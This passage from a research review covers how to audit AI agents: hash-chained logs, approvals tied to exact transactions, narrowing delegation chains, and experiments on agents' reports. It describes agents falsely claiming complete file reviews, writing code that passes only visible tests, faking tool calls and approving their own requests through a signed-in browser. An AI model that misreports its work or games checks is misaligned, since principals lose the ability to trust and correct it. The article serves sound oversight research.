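The assumption that agents never record actions they did not take is doubtful, since agents sometimes report work they have not done. Dropping it would only add possible histories, so any claim the audit trail could not prove before would still be unproven. But the auditor could no longer take the agent's own entry as proof that it sent the press email, and would need the gateway's record or another independent one to identify the sender.

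The assumption about signed-in accounts is more worrying in practice. An agent that controls a browser where Alvarez is signed in might approve its own request, and the authorization server would record the approval as Alvarez's.

Zhao presents the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. For instance, the gateway's log records every external email only if no email can leave by another route. The paper does not address responsibility along a delegation chain or rules that depend on meaning, such as "disclose no identifying information".

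### A valid chain with a missing entry

Vendors often offer signed, hash-chained logs as audit trails. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the one before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i),

where r_i is the i-th record, H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. If someone later changes the second record, h_2 no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. Whoever controls the whole log could recompute them all, and could sign them again with the same key. A careful operator therefore sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party from time to time, as a checkpoint. This makes it possible to detect later changes to anything before the checkpoint.

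Suppose the agent sends four emails but the log receives only the first, second and fourth. The fourth email becomes r_3, the software computes h_3 from h_2 and r_3, and every check succeeds. Numbering the entries does not help if the same software assigns the numbers, because it will give the fourth email the number 3.

Zhao cites a test of this from another preprint, *Hearsay* (2026). A hash chain over the log that the agent's software kept about itself flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The result agrees with the proof, though the sample is small and the test does not measure how often such faults occur in real use.

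To find missing entries, an auditor has to compare the agent's log with an independent one in both directions. Any delivery missing from the agent's log was omitted, and an entry that matches no delivery may have been invented. In the email case, Brömme's coverage ratio is 3/4, with the expected number taken from the gateway.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026), a design for controlling agents' use of tools, plans a hash-chained log with regular outside timestamps. Racioppi admits that an operator could still suppress a record before the next timestamp. More frequent timestamps or a second signatory would reduce this risk.

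### Why a click is not a grant

In the email case, the agent's interface showed Alvarez the question and then recorded the answer. This record shows only that an event occurred in the interface and that the software attributed it to Alvarez's account. Zhao relies here on a draft internet standard, under which such a click authorises nothing unless it is tied to a grant that the authorization server issued. The draft leaves policies on when a grant is needed to each deployment, and this firm's policy requires one for every external email.

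An approval on an independent server can also mislead if it is unclear what the person approved. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol in which one agent's message to another carries evidence for its claims, and gives an example from an early draft. Agents choose the names of their own requests. An agent could ask permission to read a file, name the request "refund-81-approved", get Alice's approval, and then truthfully tell a payments agent that Alice had approved "refund-81-approved". The early draft accepted this claim as proven.

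The current version requires linked records of the approval, the request it answered, and the tool call behind that request. It does not count approvals by agents or approvals the system has marked as self-approved. A sender could still cite Alice's approval of a $5 refund in a message asking for $50. The receiving program therefore also has to check that the approved tool and details match the new request, or that the approval produced the grant under which the sender is acting.

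*Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct remedy for payments that need two approvals. The system computes a digest by hashing the exact transaction, including the payer, payee, destination, amount and currency. Any material change produces a different digest, and the payment cannot proceed until both approvals refer to the same one. If the first approver saw a payment of 500 and someone then changed it to 12,000, the second approval would not match the first.

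A digest guarantees that both people approved the same payment, but not that the payment is correct. In the supplier case, two approvers could have signed the same digest of a payment to the criminal's account.

Another danger is that an approval can be reused. Ghosh notes that an approval matched by tool and details also covers every later message in which both are the same, so a one-time approval needs something unique, such as a request number. In Blackburn and colleagues' system, the final permission to pay is a credential that works only once, for one exact transaction.

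### Authority that can only narrow

When a task passes through several agents, each needs some authority to do its part. In *Mandato*, the principal signs a mandate that lists which tools an agent may use, within what limits, until when, and whether a person must confirm each call. If the mandate allows it, the agent may issue a narrower one to another agent. The new mandate cannot add tools, loosen limits, expire later or drop a requirement for human confirmation.

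Say a treasurer lets a payments agent pay approved suppliers up to 10,000 each until Friday, with human confirmation. The agent can authorise a second agent to make payments up to 2,000 until Wednesday, still with human confirmation. When the second agent tries to make a payment, a proxy between it and the payment tool checks the whole chain of mandates back to the treasurer. The proxy uses fixed rules, not a language model, and blocks anything the chain does not permit. If the payment tool accepts connections only from the proxy, the agent cannot bypass it, and the proxy's log should cover every call to that tool.

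Ghosh has a similar rule and proves that it works. Let S_0 be the set of requests that a person's original grant allows, and S_1, S_2 and so on the sets that later grants in the chain allow. The checker accepts a new grant only if each limit in the parent follows from a limit in the child, so that

S_k ⊆ … ⊆ S_1 ⊆ S_0.

No agent anywhere in the chain can therefore make a request that the person's grant excludes. The checker only looks the limits up in a fixed table, without reasoning about them further, so it can refuse valid grants. For example, it will not accept "at least 81 and at most 81" in place of "exactly 81". A person must approve the exact terms of the first grant in a chain, and that grant lasts at most 24 hours. Nobody can revoke it before it expires, whereas *Mandato* includes revocation.

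The proof covers each request separately, so it does not show that agents will stay within a shared total. Suppose a mandate allows 10,000 in total, and its holder gives two other agents mandates for 10,000 each. Neither new mandate exceeds the original, but together they allow 20,000. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation among the design's unsolved problems. Blackburn and colleagues propose reserving part of the limit before each payment, so that two simultaneous payments cannot use the same money.

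A chain like this gives an auditor good evidence of who was allowed to do what, but it does not show that the permitted action was sensible. Racioppi states that the limits constrain authority, not judgement.

### Grading evidence by who produced it

Ghosh divides reports of tool calls into two tiers. A report can prove a claim if a separate service ran the tool and reported the result, but never if the agent did so itself. The agent cannot write to the log that holds these reports, and the log's operator sets the tier, so an agent gains nothing by claiming the higher tier in its own report.

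*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), a protocol for deciding whether an agent has met its obligation and should be paid, uses a finer scale with six classes of evidence. The weakest is an agent's own report, followed by a report the agent has signed. A signed statement by an outside witness and a receipt from a disinterested outside system both rank higher, but the protocol does not rank them against each other. An attestation from protected hardware or a similarly secured system is stronger still, and a cryptographic proof is the strongest.

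In the supplier case, the agent's note of a phone call is in the lowest class. Signing the note moves it up one class, because the agent can no longer deny having written it, but doesn't make it more likely to be true. The carrier's log is a receipt. The parties agree in advance on a minimum class, and a checker's verdict gets no weight if the checker relied on any evidence below that minimum.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan prove that the system never issues a material payment instruction on evidence below the minimum. They acknowledge that this follows immediately from the definitions, since the protocol requires the system to block exactly those cases. The proof does not show that a checker's verdict is correct or that the parties chose the right minimum. For example, a carrier's log would meet a minimum of "receipt" without recording what anyone said on the call.

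The proof also assumes that checkers honestly declare which evidence they used. But a checker that consulted the carrier's log and also read the agent's note loses its vote if it declares both. When the checker is a language model, even an honest declaration may be wrong, because a model's recorded reasoning is a self-report and not a reliable account of why it acted as it did. It would be safer to keep the note out of the checker's prompt.

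An audit agent also produces evidence, and that evidence can be false. Brömme warns that a compromised audit agent could issue a well-formed, signed finding that misrepresents the records, and that adding another auditor may only shift the problem to that auditor. Suggested safeguards include separate signing keys, a record of the model and prompt behind each finding, and periodic human checks against the underlying records. The human checks serve the same purpose as the re-measurements in Gujarat.

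### How much of this exists

| Work | What its authors have built or tested | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao | Proofs, a worksheet and an invented case; no test of the method | Universities |
| Brömme | A conceptual model | Independent |
| Racioppi | A system under construction and a plan for testing it; no results | Hyperlabs |
| Ghosh | A working implementation, a second verifier and a benchmark | Cygnux Labs |
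| Blackburn and colleagues | Some parts in production, others in development or only proposed; no measurements | ChainIT |
| de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan | A specification with a worked scenario | Evolutionairy AI |

Four of the six come from companies writing about their own designs. In ChainIT's case, the identity records, authority records and rule engine are in production. The signed compliance decision is in development, and the interface that would feed it into the payment system is only a proposal. Enforcement at a partner's payment network depends on the partner. The company describes this list as a working classification that awaits formal sign-off.

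*PCM* has by far the most evidence behind it. Ghosh built 926 messages from real test runs, web requests, file writes and human approvals, and made 712 of them false in 16 ways. The paper's protocol rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, has no means of checking such statements, and a receiver using it accepted all 712. Models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712.

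Several of those protocols exist to establish who sent a message or who authorised a purchase, so the comparison is less damning than it looks. The same person designed *PCM* and wrote the benchmark. The protocol's guarantees also depend on the honesty of the service that keeps the log and signs the messages. The specification says a receiving agent should treat unproven claims as only the sender's word. An agent that acted on them anyway would fall for 86 of the 712 lies, or 12%.

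All 10 accepted lies involved stale evidence. Software tests passed, then the code changed and the tests failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. Blackburn and colleagues try to limit such errors by setting a maximum age for each type of evidence, shorter where the risk is higher. An age limit reduces the danger but cannot remove it, since code can change a minute after a test. If the receiver has the file a claim refers to, a better check is to compute the file's hash and compare it with the one in the claim.

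Even a fresh proof establishes only the claim as worded. In *PCM*, a proven claim that tests passed means that a separate service ran an exact command and that the command reported success. The protocol rejects commands that always report success, but some ordinary test commands also report success when an option tells them to run no tests. Ghosh therefore requires receivers to keep their own list of acceptable commands. That list is an acceptance standard, and it has to be written carefully enough to exclude such commands.

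The protocol also cannot support a claim like the one about the March emails, because each message proves only that something happened, and the sender chooses which records to include. An agent could attach valid evidence for three emails and omit a fourth. A principal who wants to know about every email still needs the gateway's full log.

### Draft standards for logs and grants

Standards bodies are working on parts of this, though as of September 2026 much of it was unfinished. The draft on confirmations and grants is *AI Identity Management System*, from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Its September version is numbered 00 and is a work in progress. A "MUST" in it applies to people who implement the draft and creates no legal duty. (The legal duty to keep logs comes from elsewhere, notably the EU's AI Act.)

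The draft requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven specified fields. Zhao points out that these fields include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log could meet this minimum and still be useless for checking policy P-7. In its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a list of risks released in December 2025, the security project OWASP does ask operators to log such details.

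NIST had two relevant documents at the initial public draft stage. One, from July 2026, provides templates for documenting datasets and models but leaves whole AI systems to future work. The templates therefore have no set place to describe an approval gate, even though a gate may determine whether a payment goes through. The other, from August, covers evaluating AI systems and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. An international standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

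Zhao, who sent NIST comments on both of its drafts, wants standards to include a separate field for approval gates and to tie each approval to the exact details it covers. Under these standards, every operator should also name a second writer, such as a gateway or an authorization server, for each kind of consequential action, and regularly compare that writer's records with the agent's. The second log would also contain personal data, so it should hold only the fields that the decision rule needs.

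## Experiments on acceptance: is reported work done, and do tests capture the requirement?

An auditor can check an agent's report against a record of what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for 1,140 file reviews. They used only the agent's own transcript to decide whether a report was an overclaim, regardless of what the agent intended or whether its conclusions were right.

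### Reading the files, and saying so

The test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a planning brief drawn from a software team's backlog. Each task has between 100 and 519 files and one to four planted defects. In the backlog, for example, a nightly backup reports success although part of it has been failing for weeks.

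Twelve models did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools. The prompts put no pressure on the agents and included a request to state how they had scoped the review. Each full set of files fit in every proprietary model's context window.

To measure which files each agent had read, software searched the results of the agent's tool calls for lines that occur in only one file. One such line made the file count as touched, even if it came from a keyword search or from a subagent (a second agent that does part of the first one's work), but seeing the file's name did not. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and classified the report.

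| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and said so | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either made a false claim or did not mention the unread files. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of the 240 proofs but reported reading all 240 in full.

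An omission can be harder to spot than a false claim. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

Runs in which the agent falsely claimed completeness missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. This is probably because the agents had read less, since they reported only 1.8% of defects when they had not seen all the relevant lines. Runs in which the agent admitted a gap missed defects at an even higher rate, partly because many were proof reviews, where defects were hard to find. But someone who reads "I have not opened 113 of these proofs" knows to get them checked.

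The classifying model judged each incomplete run eight more times and reached the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report was silent or false, which does not affect the 80.4%. But repetition would not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

OverclaimBench counts a file as read if the agent read at least one line, which is generous to the agents. They read every line that the software could measure in only 19.3% of runs, and in 17.8% of the runs where they read at least part of every file, they read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol read some of each of the 240 proofs, covering 57% of the lines, and reported reading all 240. OverclaimBench counts this as a complete review, and the model did find all three defects. A principal who needs every line read should expect more false claims than the headline figures indicate.

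Even when the agent had been shown every relevant line, it failed to report the defect 16.8% of the time. In some tests with a single faulty proof, it restated the bad step in its correct form and then certified the proof.

The rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. I would not expect a check of forty bank changes to go wrong 68% of the time. However, researchers have also found false reports in records of real coding sessions, not only in tests.

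Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion, though they did not test this. OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims in an earlier model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure, but the three GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

### Dividing the reading among subagents

If one agent reads too little, an obvious remedy is to use several. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues gave six Claude and GPT models the same five tasks and either required or forbade subagents.

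| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all 600 reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation improved the reviews, and a principal would receive fewer misleading reports overall. But when a review was incomplete, the report almost never included an admission of this, and the number of such admissions fell from 66 to 12.

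The two sets of incomplete reviews are not alike, so comparing them does not show that delegation makes agents less honest. Some of the agents that would have admitted a gap may have finished the job once they had help, leaving mostly misleading cases among the incomplete reviews.

The experiment also pooled what the main agent and its subagents had read, so its results show whether any of them had opened a file but are little evidence of whether the main agent had good grounds for its report. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them. In a longer delegation chain, a false claim near the bottom could reach the principal in the same way.

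### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder kind of work, in which coding agents build or improve other agents. A builder receives a written requirement and a few example cases, and the researchers test what it delivers on other cases. On two of the three types of task, the researchers also compared the builders' final reports with records of the builders' actions, the files they delivered and the feedback they received.

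In an audit of 61 reports, the records contradicted 9 of the 40 that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

Four of the nine false reports were about code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its program produced the required output for both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. This resembles the stale evidence that got past Ghosh's protocol. In another case, Qwen3.6 reported that a research agent was complete and that all its citations resolved, one round after a judge had found no matching citations and scored both examples 5 out of 100.

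A principal could reasonably spend more effort checking claims of completion than admissions of failure. However, 21 reports is a small sample. If one admission in eight were false, there would still be about a 6% chance of finding no false ones among 21. Wang and colleagues also counted a report as false only if the records contradicted it, which is less likely when an admission is vague.

The agents that the builders delivered also made false reports. The researchers checked 33 agents in the remaining type of task, and in 13 cases the agent reported an outcome that its own logs or state contradicted. One reported that a change had been applied exactly once when it had not been applied at all.

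### Tests that the worker can see

Even an agent that reports its test results truthfully may have written code that passes only those tests. In *AgentSWE*, 11 runs that built an agent from scratch finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

One of these builders, Qwen3.6, wrote a database program that looked for phrases from the two examples and ran queries prepared for them. The program scored 96 on the examples. On the hidden cases, five of the six runs stopped after a hundredth of a second because the program did not recognise the request, and the sixth looked for a table that did not exist.

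Tricks like this explain only part of the gap. The hidden cases were also a harder test, because they covered parts of the written requirement that the examples left out. The optimisation tasks give a cleaner comparison, because both sets of cases came from the same pool. On those tasks, the builders' chosen versions improved by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Some of that difference is luck, since a version chosen for its high score on a small set tends to do worse on the next set.

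*SpecBench* (2026) compared visible and hidden tests on 30 large programming tasks and also found that high scores on the visible tests could substantially overstate compliance with the specification, especially on longer tasks.

Builders still need some examples. Agents that Wang and colleagues asked to translate scientific PDFs scored 0 on the hidden cases with no examples and averaged 34.3 with two. Two more examples did not improve the score. Telling the agents to invent and run extra test cases raised the PDF score from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the variation between runs, and barely changed the average on a second task.

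Hiding the tests does not help if they check the wrong thing. *Building to the Test* (2026) claims in its subtitle that coding agents "deliver what you check, not what you requested". Its agent had to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. The 222 hidden tests could reach the library only through a demonstration page, so an agent might pass them by making the page work while leaving the library hard to reuse.

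### What maintainers would accept

The clearest comparison between a test and a principal's judgement comes from open-source software. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 problems that users reported in Python projects. An agent writes a patch, and hidden tests check whether it fixes the problem and breaks nothing else. In a real project, a maintainer decides whether to merge the patch into the main code.

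For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 patches by AI agents. The agents used five models released in 2024 and 2025. For each patch, the maintainers said whether they would merge it or request changes, and gave their main reason. METR also included 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged, and did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

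The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had passed the tests and been merged. METR treated this as noise in the maintainers' judgement and divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap between acceptance rates and test scores is 35 points.

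Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem, or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and the tests did not cover those requirements. A principal who cares only whether the code works would find a smaller gap.

The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so a strict reviewer could account for much of the difference. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the human patches. Agents had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot meet the maintainers' standard, and newer models may do better.

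### Tests that reject good work

In METR's study, the tests' errors were mostly passing patches that maintainers would refuse. An audit of the same benchmark found many cases of the opposite error, in which tests reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or problem descriptions for 59.4% of them.

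- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on one particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix with a different function name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features outside the description. One problem came from a patch that had fixed three faults. The description covered one of them and the tests covered all three.
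- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

Before the benchmark's release in 2024, three experts had reviewed every problem to remove faults of this kind. The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, but it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was flawed.

METR found a much lower rate of wrongful rejection. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. The two results are compatible because the groups chose their cases differently. OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have overly strict tests. METR's 27 problems were neither a random sample nor chosen for difficulty. Its main comparison looked at patches that had passed, so it could find only tests that were too lax.

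Tests with unstated requirements also favour workers who have seen the answers. One problem required an "edit_only" parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling from its training that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. Investigating agents judged 200 of them broken, with a researcher making the final decision, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so more may be broken.

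This audit found that some tests in the benchmark were too strict or enforced requirements missing from the prompt, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the problem the engineers reported most often was lax tests, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Agents may therefore be a poor choice for finding the faults that let bad work through.

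Strict tests reject more sound work, and lax tests pass more defective work. Changing a test to reduce one error can easily increase the other. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used two language models to find overly strict tests, flagging a task when both models agreed. They caught 89% of the known bad cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. According to the paper, loosening a strict test can let wrong patches through, so any repair needs checking for both errors.

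When agents write the tests, they miss some violations and reject some valid work. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from 291 specifications. Depending on the agent, the checks missed a violation on 18–35% of tasks and rejected valid work on 15–27%. GPT-5.6-sol caught violations on eight percentage points more tasks than GLM-5.3, but also rejected valid work on eight points more. A company that measured only the violations caught would have judged GPT-5.6-sol the better test-writer.

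### Writing the acceptance standard

These experiments support accepting work on evidence from its execution and giving no weight to the worker's report alone. OverclaimBench and *AgentSWE* both tested how far reports depart from the record. Neither tested whether a company that adopts this rule ends up with better work, so that benefit is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The record also has to be out of the agent's reach. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of one incident in which at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. (Whether a second agent can judge such evidence reliably is a separate experimental question.)

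A standard can also require the worker to state its coverage. OverclaimBench tested a simple request for this, and most of the incomplete reviews still produced misleading reports. A statement of coverage becomes useful when software can compare it with the record. "I read all 240 proofs" would be easy to disprove, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening 21, and it is unclear exactly what "cross-checked" means. A better standard would require the worker to list the items it examined and those it left out. I know of no test of such a rule, but it follows the same logic as the coverage ratio for phone calls.

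When an agent admits that part of its work is missing, the company should accept or pay for the part that passes its checks and ask for more work on the missing part. If the company rejects all work with admitted gaps but accepts all work falsely reported as complete, whoever adjusts the agents' prompts will soon favour prompts that produce no admissions. This prediction is an inference from the economics of checkers.

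Checks hidden from the worker have better experimental support, at least as a way to measure quality. *AgentSWE* and *SpecBench* both found failures that the visible tests had missed. Neither shows that knowing about hidden checks makes workers do better work. The OpenAI audits add the condition that the requirement should be published even when the test cases are hidden. For example, a payments agent should know that every new bank account needs a call to a known number, but it need not know which accounts the company will check this month. Hidden cases also need replacing, because repeated feedback gradually reveals them.

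Finally, the principal should judge a sample personally. METR found that doing this gives a different answer from automated tests. Nobody has run a trial to see whether regular sampling improves agents' work. The closest evidence comes from Gujarat, where re-measuring pollution was one part of a larger reform. METR's human patches suggest that it would also be useful to mix in work already known to be good, to see how often the principal rejects sound work by mistake.

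The sample should include work that the tests rejected. Suppose the company accepts a supplier's new bank account only if the carrier's log shows a call. A supplier who confirms the change in person will fail this check, and the company will never discover the mistaken rejection by sampling the payments that went through.

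## Experiments on reviewers and approval gates

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested language models as judges of changes to computer networks. Each agent in the experiment can configure and inspect only one router. An agent may configure its own router correctly and traffic may still be blocked by a router it cannot see, so evidence that a change worked has to come from all the routers together.

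### Twenty-four flawed dossiers

The EvidenceNet system works from a list written before the job starts. For each fact that must be true at the end, the list specifies which router to query, the exact command to run and the result that counts as success. After the agents have made their changes, trusted software runs the commands and stores every result in an evidence dossier with its source, the time and a hash. Fixed rules check that the dossier is complete and that each result came from the right router after the latest change and meets its success condition. A verifier agent also reads the dossier, and the job counts as finished only if the dossier passes these checks and the verifier accepts it.

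To test the verifier, Zhang and colleagues took clean dossiers from six successful jobs and made four altered copies of each. Every altered copy had one visible defect:

- a snapshot that was out of date
- output attributed to a command that was not on the list
- an observation that a later one contradicted
- a monitoring summary presented as a router's raw output

The system's rules did not cover these defects, so only the verifier could catch them. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, each judged every dossier three times without knowing which ones the researchers had altered. Both accepted all 6 clean dossiers and all 24 altered ones every time. A narrow rule-based checker accepted all the clean dossiers and rejected all the altered ones.

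The checker had an easier job than the models because the researchers wrote it to look for those four defects, and it would have missed any other kind. The models did not see its rules and might have done better with them, as might larger models. The 24 altered dossiers also came from only six jobs. But the two models agreed perfectly, so an operator who asked both for a second opinion would have felt reassured.

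Another test used 27 dossiers with results from the wrong router, substituted records, or results that a later fault had made out of date. EvidenceNet's rules rejected all 27 without the verifier's help, while a method that judged only the content of the results accepted them all. In 45 separate runs, the full system accepted all 32 jobs that had succeeded and rejected the 13 that had failed.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their experiments show no benefit from the verifier. In their design, the verifier can refuse a dossier but cannot overturn a refusal by the rules, which can check only what is on the list.

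### When a reviewer may change a decision

A reviewer who finds a fault may be allowed to object to the decision or to replace it. Ali (2026) studied the power to replace decisions in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*. One agent had to choose the best option that met a hard constraint from a table of seven. A second agent, running the same model, reviewed the choice.

The experiment used two sets of 96 invented tasks. In the policy tasks, the choice had to be acceptable to one protected party and then come as close as possible to what everyone wanted. In the portfolio tasks, a set of public projects had to meet limits on cost and on coverage of a protected group, and then bring the most benefit. The models were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, both small enough to run on a laptop-class chip.

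Ali applied two rules to the same reviews:

- Broad override: the reviewer's recommendation replaces the original decision whenever software can read it.
- Evidence gate: the recommendation replaces the original only if the reviewer shows that the original broke the hard constraint and that the replacement satisfies it. Software checks the reviewer's figures against the task data.

Each original decision was correct, broke the constraint, or was permitted but not the best. The table shows what happened to two of these kinds of decision under broad override.

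| Tasks and model | Correct decisions spoiled | Permitted but inferior decisions changed to the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | 89% | 2% |
| Policy, Mistral | 89% | 6% |
| Portfolio, Qwen | 59% | 51% |
| Portfolio, Mistral | 41% | 88% |

Every figure in the table would be zero under the evidence gate, because the gate lets a reviewer change only decisions that break the constraint. For those decisions, the rates at which the two rules led to the best option differed by at most 2 percentage points.

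Which rule is better overall depends on the decisions that reach the reviewer. Let π_C, π_V and π_U be the shares that are correct, in violation, and permitted but inferior. Let δ be the gate's advantage over broad override for each kind, in percentage points. The gate's overall advantage is

Δ = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U.

For Qwen on the portfolio tasks, the gate's advantage is 59.4 percentage points when the proposed decision is correct, −2.1 when it is in violation and −51.0 when it is inferior. If 80% of decisions are correct, 10% are in violation and 10% are inferior, the gate leads to the best option 42 points more often. If only 20% are correct and 70% are inferior, it does so 24 points less often. A company that installs a better proposing agent and keeps its old reviewer may therefore need to reduce the reviewer's powers.

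Ali also let the models make the original decisions on the policy tasks. Qwen got 8 of 96 right. Under broad override, its reviewer corrected 2 wrong decisions but changed 7 of the 8 right ones to wrong ones. The gate allowed 1 correction and no new errors. Mistral's reviewer corrected 6 wrong decisions but changed all 4 right ones to wrong ones, and the gate blocked all of these changes.

These scores penalise every decision short of the best equally, though a company would usually rather pay a supplier a day late than pay a fraudster. The gate did better at preventing breaches of the constraints. With equal numbers of the three kinds of decision, it raised the share of portfolio choices that met the constraints by 28.5 percentage points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral.

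The reviewers may have changed correct decisions only because the form asked them for a recommendation. In a follow-up with 48 tasks, Ali let them choose between keeping, replacing and escalating the decision. Qwen kept all 48 correct decisions, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral replaced all 48 correct decisions with worse ones. Neither model escalated any case, so including an escalation option in the instructions does not ensure that an agent will use it.

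All these tasks had a known right answer and a constraint that software could check, which many real decisions lack.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Ali's proposer and reviewer ran the same model, but using a different model for the reviewer would not necessarily make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors also overlap, and that they overlap more when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. A company that replaces a weak reviewer with a strong one may therefore get a reviewer that makes fewer errors but whose errors overlap more with the proposer's.

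*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In a vote among 15 models, the majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a vote could not identify which model that was.

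*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If verdicts on finished work were as closely correlated, adding a second checker would reduce the defective share in the earlier example from 2.3% to only 1.9%. With independent errors, it would fall to 0.5%. This is only an illustration, because forecasting differs from deciding whether to accept or reject work.

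Disagreement between models can still be useful. A company can send disputed items to a person instead of taking a vote, and that person might find that the only model to disagree was right. This does not help with items on which every model makes the same mistake, such as the 24 dossiers.

A reviewer may also be biased towards its own work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as judge. In *UDA* (2025), some models rated their own answers up to 90% higher than other judges did, while others rated theirs up to 38% lower. On a second dataset, the range was 56% higher to 21% lower.

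A model may rate its own answer highly because the answer is good or because the model is biased towards its own work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that separate the two explanations by using tasks with checkable answers. It also describes studies that found judges favouring models from their own family or models that behave similarly. Removing the author's name may not help. According to *UDA*, large models tend to favour their own answers even when these are anonymous, and the preference shrinks when the judge sees real names.

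Most of this research concerns exam questions, forecasts and ratings of text, so a company cannot use it to determine how often a particular checker makes mistakes on a particular agent's work. The company has to measure that itself, by testing the checker on work with known errors.

### Separating proposal, approval and action

Other experiments have tested arrangements in which no agent can both propose an action and carry it out. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) divided the work into four roles. A planner proposes an action. A policy gate with fixed rules allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the records. Each approval can be used only once, and only for the exact file the gate examined.

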